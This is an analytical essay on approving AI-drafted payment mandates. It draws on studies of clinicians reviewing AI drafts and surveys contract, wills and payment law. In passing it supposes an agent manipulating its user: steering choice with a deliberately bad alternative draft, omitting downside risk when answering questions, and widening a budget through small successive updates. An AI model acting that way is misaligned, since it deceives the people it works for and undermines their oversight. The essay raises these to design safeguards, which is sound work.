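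It helps them less with "somewhere quiet", because a display computed from the mandate can include only what the mandate contains. A template can make some omissions visible. Its designers knew that people care about refunds, so it could print "Refundable rate required: no" even when the draft has no refund clause. They could add a line for noise too, but they can't foresee everything users might ask for, such as a room without a carpet or a hotel that an ex-husband doesn't use. To find such an omission, someone has to compare the draft with the original request, and the user may be the only person who remembers it.

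## Whether people notice and correct what is wrong

For several years, doctors have been checking replies that a language model drafts in their name to messages patients send through online portals. The doctor edits the draft and sends it. This is fairly close to approving a mandate, because the draft is fluent and mostly right, and the person who approves it is responsible for any errors.

### Doctors and their drafts

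In a 2024 study, Shan Chen and colleagues had six radiation oncologists answer simulated questions from cancer patients, first unaided and then by editing drafts from GPT-4. The edited replies were closer in content to the drafts than to what the doctors had written by themselves.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 study in which Biro and colleagues had 20 primary care doctors each review AI drafts for 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors missed 66.6 per cent of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor dealt with all four. The medical reference service epocrates adds that 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts went out unedited. Yet 90 per cent of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

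The experiment was small, and no real patient depended on the replies. People who use agents might do better, because they know what they asked for and their own money is at stake, or worse, because they lack a doctor's training and professional duty to check.

In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited an AI draft, and a third told the model what to change. The doctors who could edit the drafts themselves changed only 34 of the 144, or 23.6 per cent.

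Doctors reviewing the drafts left in some advice they wouldn't have given. In one draft, patients could wash their hair a week after surgery. The doctor who reviewed it would have said two weeks, but didn't change it because it was "not completely wrong". A user who wanted a $200 cap might likewise accept a draft that set it at $220.

But the AI drafts also helped. Other doctors in the study, who didn't know how each answer had been written, rated both kinds of AI-assisted answer as more accurate, more complete and safer than answers written from scratch. Answers written from scratch received 14 harmful ratings, and edited drafts received seven. People who had to write their own mandates would probably make plenty of mistakes too, such as forgetting an expiry date.

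In everyday practice, clinicians often ignore AI-drafted replies to patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the records of 75 health professionals in New York City and put overall use at 19.4 per cent. Doctors can write their own reply when they dislike a draft, which users can't easily do with a mandate.

Some evidence suggests that drafts need far more editing than the eye doctors gave them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, reports that clinicians in real-world pilots nearly always needed to edit the drafts before sending them. The difference may arise because a general question about cataract surgery can be answered without knowing the patient, while a reply to a particular patient depends on facts that the model may not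 have. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes a Dartmouth analysis of more than 146,000 conversations in which drafts often missed the clinical context. An agent that books a hotel has the same difficulty if it doesn't know that the conference might move.

Newer models write better drafts. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing which system wrote them. On a four-point scale of how much editing a reply seemed to need, drafts from the tool built into the hospital's records software averaged 2.38, while drafts from the hospital's own systems, built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 1.46 and 1.41. These ratings don't show whether clinicians would catch the remaining errors.

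### How many wrong limits get through

The share of mandates that users sign with a wrong limit depends on how often drafts are wrong and how often users catch it:

wrong mandates = wrong drafts × (1 − catch rate)

For illustration, suppose 10 per cent of drafts contain a wrong limit and users catch 35 per cent of those, slightly more than the doctors did. If users correct everything they catch and then sign, 6.5 per cent of all mandates will have a wrong limit.

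| Users catch this share of wrong limits | Share of all mandates signed with a wrong limit |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 20% | 8% |
| **35%** | **6.5%** |
| 50% | 5% |
| 80% | 2% |
| 95% | 0.5% |

Someone who signs 20 mandates a year at the 35 per cent rate has about a 74 per cent chance of signing at least one with a wrong limit, if the errors are independent. Many of these errors will be harmless, such as a wrong cap the agent never reaches.

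It may be easier to improve the drafts than to get users to catch more errors. If only 5 per cent of drafts contained a wrong limit, users with the same catch rate would sign a wrong limit in 3.25 per cent of cases. To get the same result without better drafts, users would have to catch 67.5 per cent of the errors, nearly twice the original rate.

But users might check less carefully as drafts improve. If 2 per cent of drafts were wrong and users caught only a tenth of the errors, they would sign 1.8 per cent of all drafts with a wrong limit. That is still much better than 6.5 per cent, but an attacker who planted a false limit would get it past 90 per cent of users instead of 65 per cent.

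Approval rates can't show how well people check an agent's requests. Coding agents, which write and run software, often ask permission before they run a command or change a file, and their makers can count how often users say yes. But if 10 per cent of requests should be refused, perfect reviewers will approve 90 per cent, those who catch 35 per cent of the bad requests will approve 96.5 per cent, and those who approve everything without reading it will approve 100 per cent. A high approval rate is therefore alarming only if many of the requests were bad, which can't be determined from the rate.

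### When users review an agent's plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), a study of agents for everyday tasks, resembles the use of mandates more closely than the medical research does. In a simulated environment, 248 people used an agent for six tasks, including flight bookings and credit card payments. The agent wrote a plan with numbered steps and then carried it out. The researchers varied whether users took part in the planning, the execution or both.

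Users who took part could repair imperfect plans and fix mistakes in execution, which improved the results. But taking part didn't help them trust the agent when it was right and doubt it when it was wrong. He and colleagues suggest that a plan can mislead people simply by looking plausible. A hotel mandate with sensible headings and round numbers could mislead them in the same way.

Involvement also placed a high mental load on users and made them less confident in their decisions, and in some tasks users made the plan worse. He and colleagues therefore recommend fitting the amount of involvement to the task and the person. For a mandate, that could mean asking the user more questions about a $759 hotel stay than about a $12 bag of coffee.

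### Six ways to involve the user

A provider could ask the user to do any of the following before signing.

| Method | In the hotel example | Main weakness | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | Read the draft and press a button | One bad clause may not seem worth starting again | Lowest |
| Edit the fields | Change $220 to $200 | The user has to notice the problem first | Low if nothing needs changing |
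| Answer questions before drafting | Say whether "about $200" includes taxes | The agent chooses the questions | Several answers each time |
| State key limits before seeing the draft | Type "$600 in total, refundable" | The form covers only a few limits | Two or three answers each time |
| Choose between differing drafts | Pick the refundable or the non-refundable version | Both drafts may leave out "quiet" | Reading the differences |
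| Confirm only the inferred clauses | Approve each clause that the agent added | A vague request produces a long list | Depends on the request |

An approve-or-reject button is suitable when the user can judge the whole draft at a glance. Otherwise it offers less protection than the doctors had, because they could correct a faulty sentence and keep the rest.

Editable fields remove that problem, but editing takes time. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, doctors spent an average of 28 seconds on a draft, compared with 52 seconds to write an answer from scratch. Editing a draft took them about 50 seconds, so a draft that needed changes saved them almost no time. The ability to edit may also reassure people without making them check. In earlier research cited by He and colleagues, people became more willing to use an imperfect algorithm once they could modify its results.

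Editing also works better for removing things than for adding them. Sharma and colleagues counted 39 deletions and 27 substitutions when doctors edited directly, but additions in only 14 answers. The hotel user would have to add "somewhere quiet" back to the mandate, and the screen would have no field for it.

The user could instead tell the agent what to change. The eye doctors found this less demanding than typing their own edits, and they changed more drafts this way (35.4 per cent). But each changed draft took an average of 2.6 instructions and about 85 seconds, and the method sometimes introduced new errors. The study's software highlighted every change in green or red. A mandate screen would need to highlight changes too, because an agent told to lower the cap could also change the refund rule.

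Questions the agent asks before drafting help with limits the user hasn't thought about. One eye doctor described worrying about forgetting something when writing from scratch, and a question about refunds would help with that. But there is little direct evidence that such questions prevent wrong limits, and a leading question can lead the user to state the agent's preference as their own.

The best evidence for stating limits first comes from research on cognitive forcing, which means making people think before they accept an AI's advice. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three such designs with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. One made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, one made them wait for it, and one showed it only if they asked. The designs reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing an explanation, and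 the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, which would tempt a provider that wants happy users to drop them.

With a mandate, software can also do some of the checking. If the user types "$600 in total, refundable" into the trusted surface before the draft appears, ordinary code can compare those limits with the draft. It would flag the non-refundable rate and a cap that allows $759 in total, even if the user never reads the draft. If half of all wrong limits concerned price or refunds, and the software caught 95 per cent of those while users caught 35 per cent of the rest, together they would catch 65 per cent. The share of mandates signed with a wrong limit would then fall from 6.5 per cent to 3.5 per cent.

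Less evidence supports having the user choose between two drafts. A second draft shows the user that an alternative exists, which a single draft may not do. But if one agent writes both, it can steer the user towards the draft it prefers by making the other one bad, such as a refundable option with a $150 cap that no hotel nearby would meet. Getting the second draft from an independent model would be safer, though the casino experiments suggest that seeing the options side by side could still sway the user's choice.

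Asking the user to confirm only the inferred clauses would save little time in the labelled hotel record. Only one of the nine clauses, "three nights", came directly from the user, so they would still have eight to confirm and would probably start approving them without reading them. It would be better to ask about the dates, the price cap and the refund rule, which could cost the most if wrong. Confirming only the inferred clauses would save much more time on a detailed request, or on a weekly grocery order where the user has already confirmed most of the clauses.

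*AAuth in a Working Agent Fleet* (2026) describes an operator whose agents write software and manage tasks, with about a hundred items waiting for human approval. At one minute each, reviewing them would take an hour and 40 minutes. The operator approves mechanical, reversible items in batches and considers the others one by one. This seems sensible, but the document reports no error rates, so it isn't evidence that the operator catches more mistakes this way.

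### Questioning the agent before approval

A user who doesn't understand a draft could ask the agent about it. AAuth, a proposed protocol for giving agents access to online services, includes a way to do this. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026, version dated 25 September) calls the approved task a mission.

1. The agent describes the task in ordinary language and sends it to the user's person server, a service that the user chooses to handle consent. It can also list the tools and websites it expects to use.
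2. The server can approve the mission itself or show it to the user.
3. The user can ask questions, which the server passes to the agent. The server must limit the number of rounds, and Hardt recommends a maximum of five.
4. The user or the server can change the description before approval.
5. The server computes a hash of the approved mission, which identifies the mission from then on.

In Hardt's example, an agent proposes to plan and book a trip to Japan for two adults with a "budget around $5k", and the approved mission keeps that wording. AP2 would need an exact limit, but an AAuth mission can be vague, so it could also include a phrase like "somewhere quiet". Hardt argues that whether a request is appropriate depends on context that no shared technical vocabulary can capture. The person server therefore judges later requests against the mission, and it may leave that decision to the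 user, an automated system or another AI agent.

The drawback is that someone has to interpret "around $5k" or "quiet" later. A hotel's software can't enforce either term, and it doesn't receive the mission text. The lists of approved tools and websites aren't hard limits either, because an agent may seek access to other websites during the mission, and the protocol can't stop it from using other tools on its own computer. The example also contains a mismatch that a reader might miss. The agent proposes tools for searching the web, booking flights and booking hotels, but the approved list contains web search and a tool for reading files, which the agent never proposed.

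The approving server can also add its own text to the mission. In an earlier version of the mission design, from April, Hardt describes an agent that proposes to research "our top 3 competitors" and a server that adds the companies' names and a folder for the report. These additions are helpful, but a user who wants to check the mission then has to read the server's text as well as the agent's.

The user's questions give the agent another chance to persuade. If the hotel user asks why the draft allows non-refundable rooms, the agent could reply that they are usually cheaper and that conferences rarely move. Both statements may be true, but the agent would be leaving out the $759 the user could lose. Readers in the e-book experiment often followed this kind of persuasion. Asking questions also doesn't help with clauses the user hasn't noticed.

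Hardt recognises this danger, and writes that the agent "chooses the words and gains from being believed". The person server must attribute the agent's answers to the agent and make them look different from information from the website or service. It also must not approve access on the agent's word alone if the service has described the same operation. For a specific hotel, the server could show the hotel's cancellation terms beside the agent's answer. But when the agent drafts an open mandate, nobody has chosen a hotel, so there may be no terms to show. Attribution may also have little effect, as with the "Sponsored" labels on the e-books.

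Ordinary software could answer some of the questions instead of the agent. It could use the mandate and the number of nights to calculate the most the user might pay before taxes, and show whether the mandate requires a refundable room. The agent would then need to answer only questions about its reasons.

An agent can also widen a mission after approval by sending updates. It could start with a hotel budget of $200 a night and ask for $220, then $240, then $260, each with a reasonable explanation. Hardt warns that users might accept a series of small changes they would have refused as a single proposal. Whenever the agent asks for another update, the server should show the original mission and all the accepted updates. The user would then see that $260 is $60 above the original budget, not just $20 above the last one.

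The person server keeps a log of the mission that includes the questions and answers. An investigator could use it to find out what the agent told the user about refunds. But Hardt's list of the log's contents doesn't mention the agent's original proposal, and the approved mission contains only the final text. Unless the server also keeps the proposal, nobody will be able to tell which words the user changed.

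### What an edit proves

If the user changes the cap from $220 to $200, they almost certainly read that line and had a view about it. The edit is better evidence of what they want than a signature on an unchanged draft. But someone who would have typed $180 into an empty box might have stopped at $200 because the draft began at $220. An edit is also weaker evidence if the agent suggested it, for example by asking, "Shall I raise the cap to $240 so that I have more choice?"

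An edit to one clause is weak evidence that the user caught any errors in the others. In Biro and colleagues' experiment, at least 13 of the 20 doctors reviewing each faulty draft left its error in place or only partly fixed it. If the figures from epocrates give the range across the four drafts, only seven to nine doctors sent each one unedited, so at least four edited each draft without fully correcting its error.

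A user who leaves a clause unedited may have agreed with it, overlooked it, or disliked it too little to bother changing it, as with the advice about washing hair. In the 10 per cent example, an unedited clause is correct about 93 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent before review. If users caught 80 per cent of the errors, the figure would be about 98 per cent.

The time a user spends on the approval screen can help a little in judging whether they read the limits. From the averages that Sharma and colleagues report, the eye doctors spent about 21 seconds on each draft they left unedited. The drafts were about 60 words long, so the doctors had time to read them, and leaving a draft unedited doesn't show that they didn't. A user who approves a page of limits in two seconds can't have read it, but one who takes 40 seconds may not have read it either, since they may have been doing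 something else.

If banks or courts treated edits as proof of careful review, providers would have a reason to encourage meaningless ones. An agent could write "two guests" in the hotel draft, knowing that the user was travelling alone. The user would change it to one, and the record would seem to show that they had examined the draft. To read the record fairly, a bank or court would need to check whether the user had edited the clause in dispute.

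Providers could measure attention more directly by repeating the method of Biro and colleagues. With users' agreement, a provider could occasionally put a false limit in a draft, record whether the user caught it, and remove it before it took effect. Some users would find this annoying, and it wouldn't prove that a particular user had read a particular clause. But the provider could replace the 35 per cent in the calculation with a measured catch rate, and check whether a new approval screen had improved that rate.

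## How the law treats a text signed by one party and written by another

When a user disputes a purchase, the bank will probably look at the signed mandate first. Under AP2's dispute rules, a mandate that passes every check can serve as evidence of what the user saw. In a dispute over the non-refundable room, that evidence favours the hotel, because nothing in the mandate shows that the agent added the clause on its own.

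Version 0.1 of AP2, since replaced, included a table of likely disputes and the key evidence in each. In "Mispick, Approved by User", the agent picks blue shoes instead of red and the user approves the order anyway. The key evidence is the signed order, which shows the blue shoes. In another scenario, the agent buys something outside the signed limits, and comparing the limits with the order reveals this. The table has no scenario in which the limits themselves are wrong. A bank might therefore treat the hotel user's complaint as "First-Party Misuse", where a customer makes a purchase and later claims fraud to get a refund. The key evidence in that scenario is also the signed mandate.

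The table was only a guide, because each payment network sets its own liability rules. Version 0.2 does not cover how disputes are handled, but it lists who may be able to supply the records. The shopping agent or the merchant can supply the checkout mandate, and the agent, the credential provider, the card network or the payment processor can supply the payment mandate. The user is on neither list and might have to ask the company whose agent wrote the draft for a copy.

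AP2's documentation presents "non-repudiable proof of intent from the user" as an answer to agent error, but that proof counts against the user if the agent wrote the wrong limits.

*ADRP* (2026), an Internet-Draft about disputes between agents, argues that once there is proof of what an agent did, the parties will dispute what its instructions meant. It cites Kleros, an online arbitration service, where about 40 per cent of cases are about an ambiguous specification rather than whether something happened. Those cases aren't about mandates, but courts have dealt with similar arguments over documents for centuries.

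### Signing without reading

A signature on a contract generally binds the signer whether or not they read the text, a rule American lawyers call the duty to read. In the best-known English example, *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), a café owner bought a cigarette machine that didn't work properly. She had signed an order form whose small print excluded the seller's liability, and the court held her to it although she hadn't read it.

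The business has to prove that the customer signed. The customer then has to prove a recognised excuse, such as fraud or misrepresentation. In *Curtis v Chemical Cleaning* (1951), a shop assistant told a customer that a form excluded liability only for damage to the beads and sequins on her dress, when it excluded liability for all damage. The cleaners stained the dress, and the court didn't let them rely on the form.

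An agent that told its user "you can cancel any time" while drafting a clause that allowed non-refundable rooms would be acting much like that shop assistant. But the shop assistant worked for the business that wanted to rely on the form. Here the hotel has told the user nothing false, so the user's complaint would normally be against the agent's provider.

The duty to read exists mainly because other people rely on signatures. The hotel can see that the user approved non-refundable rooms, but it can't see the conversation in which they never mentioned refunds. It would be hard on the hotel to lose the money because of a misreading it couldn't detect. The provider has a much weaker claim to have relied on the signature, because its software received the original request and wrote the clause.

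### Unclear terms

Courts can read an unclear term against the party who supplied it, a rule lawyers call *contra proferentem*. The person invoking it must show that the words have more than one reasonable meaning, and courts often try other ways of settling the meaning first. Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 has a firmer version for contracts between traders and consumers, where the meaning most favourable to the consumer prevails.

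If the hotel draft had said only "at most $220 a night", the user could argue that this included taxes and that they owed at most $660 for three nights, not $759. But the actual draft says "before taxes and fees", so the user can't make that argument. The rule doesn't help a user who signed a clear clause they didn't want, and most of a drafting agent's errors will be in clear clauses, such as "Non-refundable rates allowed".

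It is also uncertain who supplied the words. A hotel in dispute with the user could argue that any doubt should count against the user, because the user's side wrote the mandate. If the user's dispute is with the provider, the doubt should count against the provider, whose software wrote it. The British consumer rule avoids this problem by favouring the consumer whoever wrote the text. But it applies to the terms of a consumer contract, and a court might decide that a mandate only gives the agent authority and isn't a term of the contract with the hotel.

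### Wills prepared by someone who benefits

Whoever asks an English court to accept a will must prove that the person who made it knew and approved of its contents. Usually it's enough to show that a mentally capable person signed it in the proper way. In *Barry v Butlin* (1838), the judges held that this is not enough when the person who prepared the will also benefits from it. The court must then be suspicious, and must not accept the will until that suspicion is removed. In that case the evidence removed the suspicion, and the court upheld the will.

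In *Wintle v Nye* (1959), the House of Lords ruled against a solicitor who had prepared a complicated will for an elderly woman with little business experience. The will left him most of her large estate. The court said that the suspicion raised when a will benefits the person who prepared it may be slight and easily dispelled, or so grave that hardly anything could remove it.

Suppose the agent's provider earns an 8 per cent commission from the three permitted sellers, or about $53 on a $660 booking. If courts applied the same rule to mandates, the provider couldn't defend that list with the signature alone. It would have to show that the user knew about the list and approved of it, for example with a record of the user editing it. The rule wouldn't apply to "three nights", because the provider gains nothing from that term.

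This seems a sensible way to assign the burden of proof, since the provider knows about its commissions and the user doesn't. But courts are strict about wills partly because the person who signed is dead and can't explain what they meant, while the hotel user can. A $53 commission is also far smaller than most of an estate, so it might raise only slight suspicion.

English contract law has a somewhat similar rule called presumed undue influence. The weaker party must show that they trusted the stronger one and that the transaction calls for an explanation. The stronger party must then provide evidence that the weaker party chose freely. Many people trust their assistants, but a three-night hotel stay at an ordinary price doesn't call for much explanation.

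Another rule about wills fits honest mistakes better. Under the Administration of Justice Act 1982, an English court can correct a will that fails to carry out the person's intentions because of a clerical error or because the drafter misunderstood the instructions. Whoever asks for the correction must prove both the intention and the cause of the error. Turning "about $200 a night" into $220 before taxes is this kind of mistake, and a stored copy of the original request would be the natural evidence.

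Courts can also correct contracts, but the test is harder to meet because another party is involved. In general, both parties must have shared the intention that the document fails to record, or one must have known that the other was mistaken. The hotel never saw the words "about $200", so neither condition is likely to be met.

### Bringing in an independent person

For some documents, the law doesn't wait for a dispute and requires an independent person to be involved before the document takes effect.

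A lasting power of attorney in England and Wales lets someone else make decisions about a person's money or health, including after that person can no longer decide for themselves. It resembles an open mandate more closely than a will does, because the signer is authorising future actions they may never see. A certificate provider has to state that, in their opinion, the signer understands the purpose of the document and the scope of the authority it gives, that nobody is using fraud or undue pressure, and that nothing else prevents the power from being created. The provider must have known the signer personally for at least two years or have relevant professional skills, and can't be a family member or someone receiving the power. In *TA v The Public Guardian* (2023), the court held that a certificate provider must form this opinion and can't just sign the form.

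In Germany, a contract to buy a house needs a notary. The notary has to find out what the parties want, explain the legal consequences, and record their intentions in clear language. The notary must also make sure that inexperienced parties aren't put at a disadvantage. Then the deed is read aloud in the notary's presence, and the parties approve and sign it. A consumer buying from a business should normally receive the text two weeks in advance. The notary often writes the deed, so German law lets someone other than the parties draft it but requires that drafter to be impartial.

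| Question | Trusted surface | Certificate provider | German notary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the signer had a chance to take in the text? | Displays it | Discusses its purpose and scope | Has it read aloud |
| Does the signer understand it? | Relies on the user to read it | Has to form an opinion | Has to explain the consequences |
| Is someone pressing the signer? | Can't tell | Has to form an opinion | May notice, and must refuse to assist with an improper deal |
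| Does the text match what the signer wants? | Can't tell | May find out through the conversation | Has to find out what the parties want |

AP2 relies on its trusted surface to get "informed user consent", which sounds like a notary's job, but deterministic code can't tell from a tap on the screen whether the user is informed. A certificate provider could ask, "What happens to your money if the conference moves?" and listen to the answer. Ordinary software could ask the same question and offer three possible answers, but someone would have to foresee that it was worth asking.

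Having a person talk the user through the terms would cost too much for most mandates. A ten-minute conversation with someone paid $30 an hour would add $5 to each one, which is too much for a bag of coffee. It would be more reasonable for an open mandate that let an agent spend $500 a month for a year, since the user would be approving up to $6,000 of purchases. These safeguards can also become routine, because a buyer can sit through a long deed without following it, just as a user can scroll past a clause.

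### The right to undo a mistake made with a machine

American law has a rule for mistakes in automated transactions that looks, at first, as if it might help the hotel user. It comes from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a law firm's guide, every state except New York has adopted it. Section 10, which the Maine Legislature enacted as *§9410. Effect of change or error*, lets an individual escape the effect of an error if all of these conditions hold:

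- The individual made the error while dealing with another person's "electronic agent", meaning an automated program.
- The program gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct the error.
- On learning of it, they promptly told the other person about the error and that they hadn't meant to be bound.
- They took reasonable steps to return whatever they received, or to destroy it if asked.
- They haven't used it or benefited from it.

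The standard example is someone who types 1,000 when they mean to order 100. The hotel user's case is different because the agent introduced the error. The user could argue that approving the draft was their own mistake, but the first condition would still require the assistant to be another person's program, and it fails if the assistant counts as the user's own.

The second condition is the biggest obstacle. The official comments on the Act encourage businesses to show a confirmation screen, and explain that the right to undo the error doesn't apply if they do. AP2's approval screen is such a screen, so the user's main protection against a bad draft also removes that right, even if most users miss the error.

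A provider can't use its terms of service to take away the rights in section 10, but adding a screen may have the same effect. That would leave the ordinary law of mistake. In the United States, when only one party was mistaken, that party can generally cancel the contract only if the mistake was important, they didn't bear the risk of it, and either the other side had reason to know of it or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. A hotel that received a valid mandate would have little reason to suspect a mistake.

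Under the Act, an electronic record isn't enforceable against its recipient if the sender prevents the recipient from storing or printing it. A provider that showed the user the mandate once, with no way to keep a copy, might have trouble enforcing it if a court regarded the provider as the sender.

A signed mandate can also weaken the protections in payment law. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, but a purchase isn't unauthorised if the buyer had the cardholder's authority, which the mandate is meant to prove.

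The European Union's second Payment Services Directive is more promising. It gives people eight weeks to claim back a payment initiated through the seller if the authorisation didn't specify the exact amount and the sum was more than they could reasonably have expected. The payer may have to prove both conditions. An open mandate seems to meet the first condition because it gives only a maximum. However, a bank could reply that the agent later signed a closed mandate with an exact price. The second condition is harder to meet, because the user approved a cap that allowed a bill of $759.

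### The UN model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. The Model Law has legal force only in countries that enact it. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide for lawmakers.

The model law attributes an automated system's action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. The guide lists factors for identifying that person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. For a hotel booking, most of these factors identify the user, although the provider may control many of the settings. An unexpected result isn't enough to deny that the action was the user's. The guide starts from the principle that a party using an automated system in its trade bears the risk of what the system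 produces.

An optional provision, article 8, softens this. The other party can't rely on an automated action if both of these are true:

1. The party using the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or should have known, that they didn't expect it.

The hotel booking would probably fail both tests. It's hard to argue that nobody could have expected a non-refundable room under a mandate that allows one, and the hotel has no sign that the user was surprised. Article 8 is more useful if the agent goes beyond the mandate, but the merchant's software should catch that anyway. The guide also says that the article doesn't allocate the burden of proof, so that would be left to each country's law.

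A newer project has the same difficulty. The working draft *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome". The first compares the system's action with the purposes stated in the contract, the second with what the parties could reasonably expect, and the third with the parameters the user set.

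The third definition works well if the user set the parameters. But if a company's agent wrote the $220 cap and a manager approved it, a $219 room is within the parameters and counts as expected, even if the manager had asked for $200. The second definition makes it easier to consider the original request. Another term would make each business guarantee that its system's settings match the contract, so a company whose agent chose the wrong settings would itself be in breach. The European Law Institute, the organisation behind the project, hasn't yet approved the draft.

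### Whose agent is it?

In law, an agent is normally a person or company with authority to act for someone else. Software isn't a legal person, so the assistant can't be the user's agent in this sense. It could be a tool the user operates, or the means by which its provider acts for the user or for a seller.

| How a court sees the assistant | The user's position against the hotel | The user's position against the provider |
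|---|---|---|
| A tool of the user | Pays as if they had booked the room themselves | Has whatever rights the service contract and consumer law give |
| The provider acting for the user | Still pays, because the mandate gave the authority | May recover the loss if the provider ignored instructions or hid a commission |
| The provider acting for the hotel | Can hold the hotel responsible for what the assistant said, and perhaps for what it knew | May have a claim if the provider misled them |

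In the first two cases the user pays the hotel, but the cases differ in whether the user can get the money back from the provider. Only the third is likely to shift the loss to the hotel. The closest real example is *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), in which the airline's chatbot told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to compensate him. But the chatbot was on the airline's own website, so there was little doubt about whom it represented.

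*Agentic commerce*, an analysis by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, quotes the legal scholar L. H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithm don't show enough intent to support a contract. "Somewhere quiet, about $200" is vague, but the agent turns it into a precise mandate, which the user signs. The signed mandate gives the hotel the evidence of intent that the instruction lacked, even though the user may never have considered the details the agent added.

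A provider might also search on the user's behalf while taking commission from sellers. An agent who owes a duty of loyalty generally needs the informed consent of the person they act for before doing this, but a provider may not owe that duty. In August 2025, the UK Supreme Court decided that car dealers who arranged loans for their customers and took commission from the lenders owed the customers no duty of loyalty, because the dealers were pursuing their own interest in selling cars. The court still ordered a lender to repay one customer, because the undisclosed commission, at 55 per cent of the total charge for credit, was large enough to help make their relationship unfair under consumer credit law.

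A company that advertises an assistant as working for its user looks more like a true agent than a car dealer does. But if the company's terms describe it as a shopping platform with paid partners, it could argue that it was selling, as the dealer was.

The UN model law doesn't settle this. According to UNCITRAL, it leaves out the relationship between the user and a company that offers the system as a service, and doesn't displace the law of agency. The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* (2025) go further, covering the design of digital assistants, the contract under which a consumer obtains one, and the supplier's liability to third parties. They are proposals for lawmakers and have no legal force. A follow-up project, described in the European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting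 and Digital Assistants*, is due to run until March 2027. No court appears to have ruled yet on a mandate written by the user's own AI agent.

### How far the comparison with human drafters goes

When a family disputes a will, its lawyers can question the solicitor who drafted it. Someone can also ask a language model why it allowed non-refundable rooms, but the model writes its explanation afterwards and may have no record of what led to the clause. The provider may also have replaced the model by then. Stored drafts are therefore more valuable than they would be with a human drafter, and California's law on AI-written police reports already requires drafts to be kept.

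An investigator can have software repeat the drafting without any memory of earlier attempts, which is impossible with a solicitor. If the provider still has the model, the instructions and the material the model read, the provider can run the hotel request 100 times. If 90 of the drafts allow non-refundable rooms, the clause was no accident, though this doesn't show whether anyone intended it. If the list always begins with the seller that pays the most commission, the provider needs to explain why.

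Human drafters also owe duties that are hard to avoid. A solicitor must take reasonable care, avoid conflicts of interest and carry insurance, and can lose the right to practise. An AI assistant's provider can write in its terms that the service comes "as is" and that the user is responsible for checking every draft, but the effect of such terms depends on the country. Under Britain's Consumer Rights Act, traders must provide services to consumers with reasonable care and skill, and can't exclude that duty by contract. Disclaimers tend to be more effective in the United States, subject to state law.

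The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. But it provides compensation only for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a purely financial loss such as the price of a hotel room.

Where a duty of care does apply, a court could ask what a competent travel agent would have done with the same request, so the user wouldn't have to prove what the model understood or intended. A travel agent would find it hard to defend booking the non-refundable room without mentioning that a refundable one cost only $36 more, even if the customer had signed the form.
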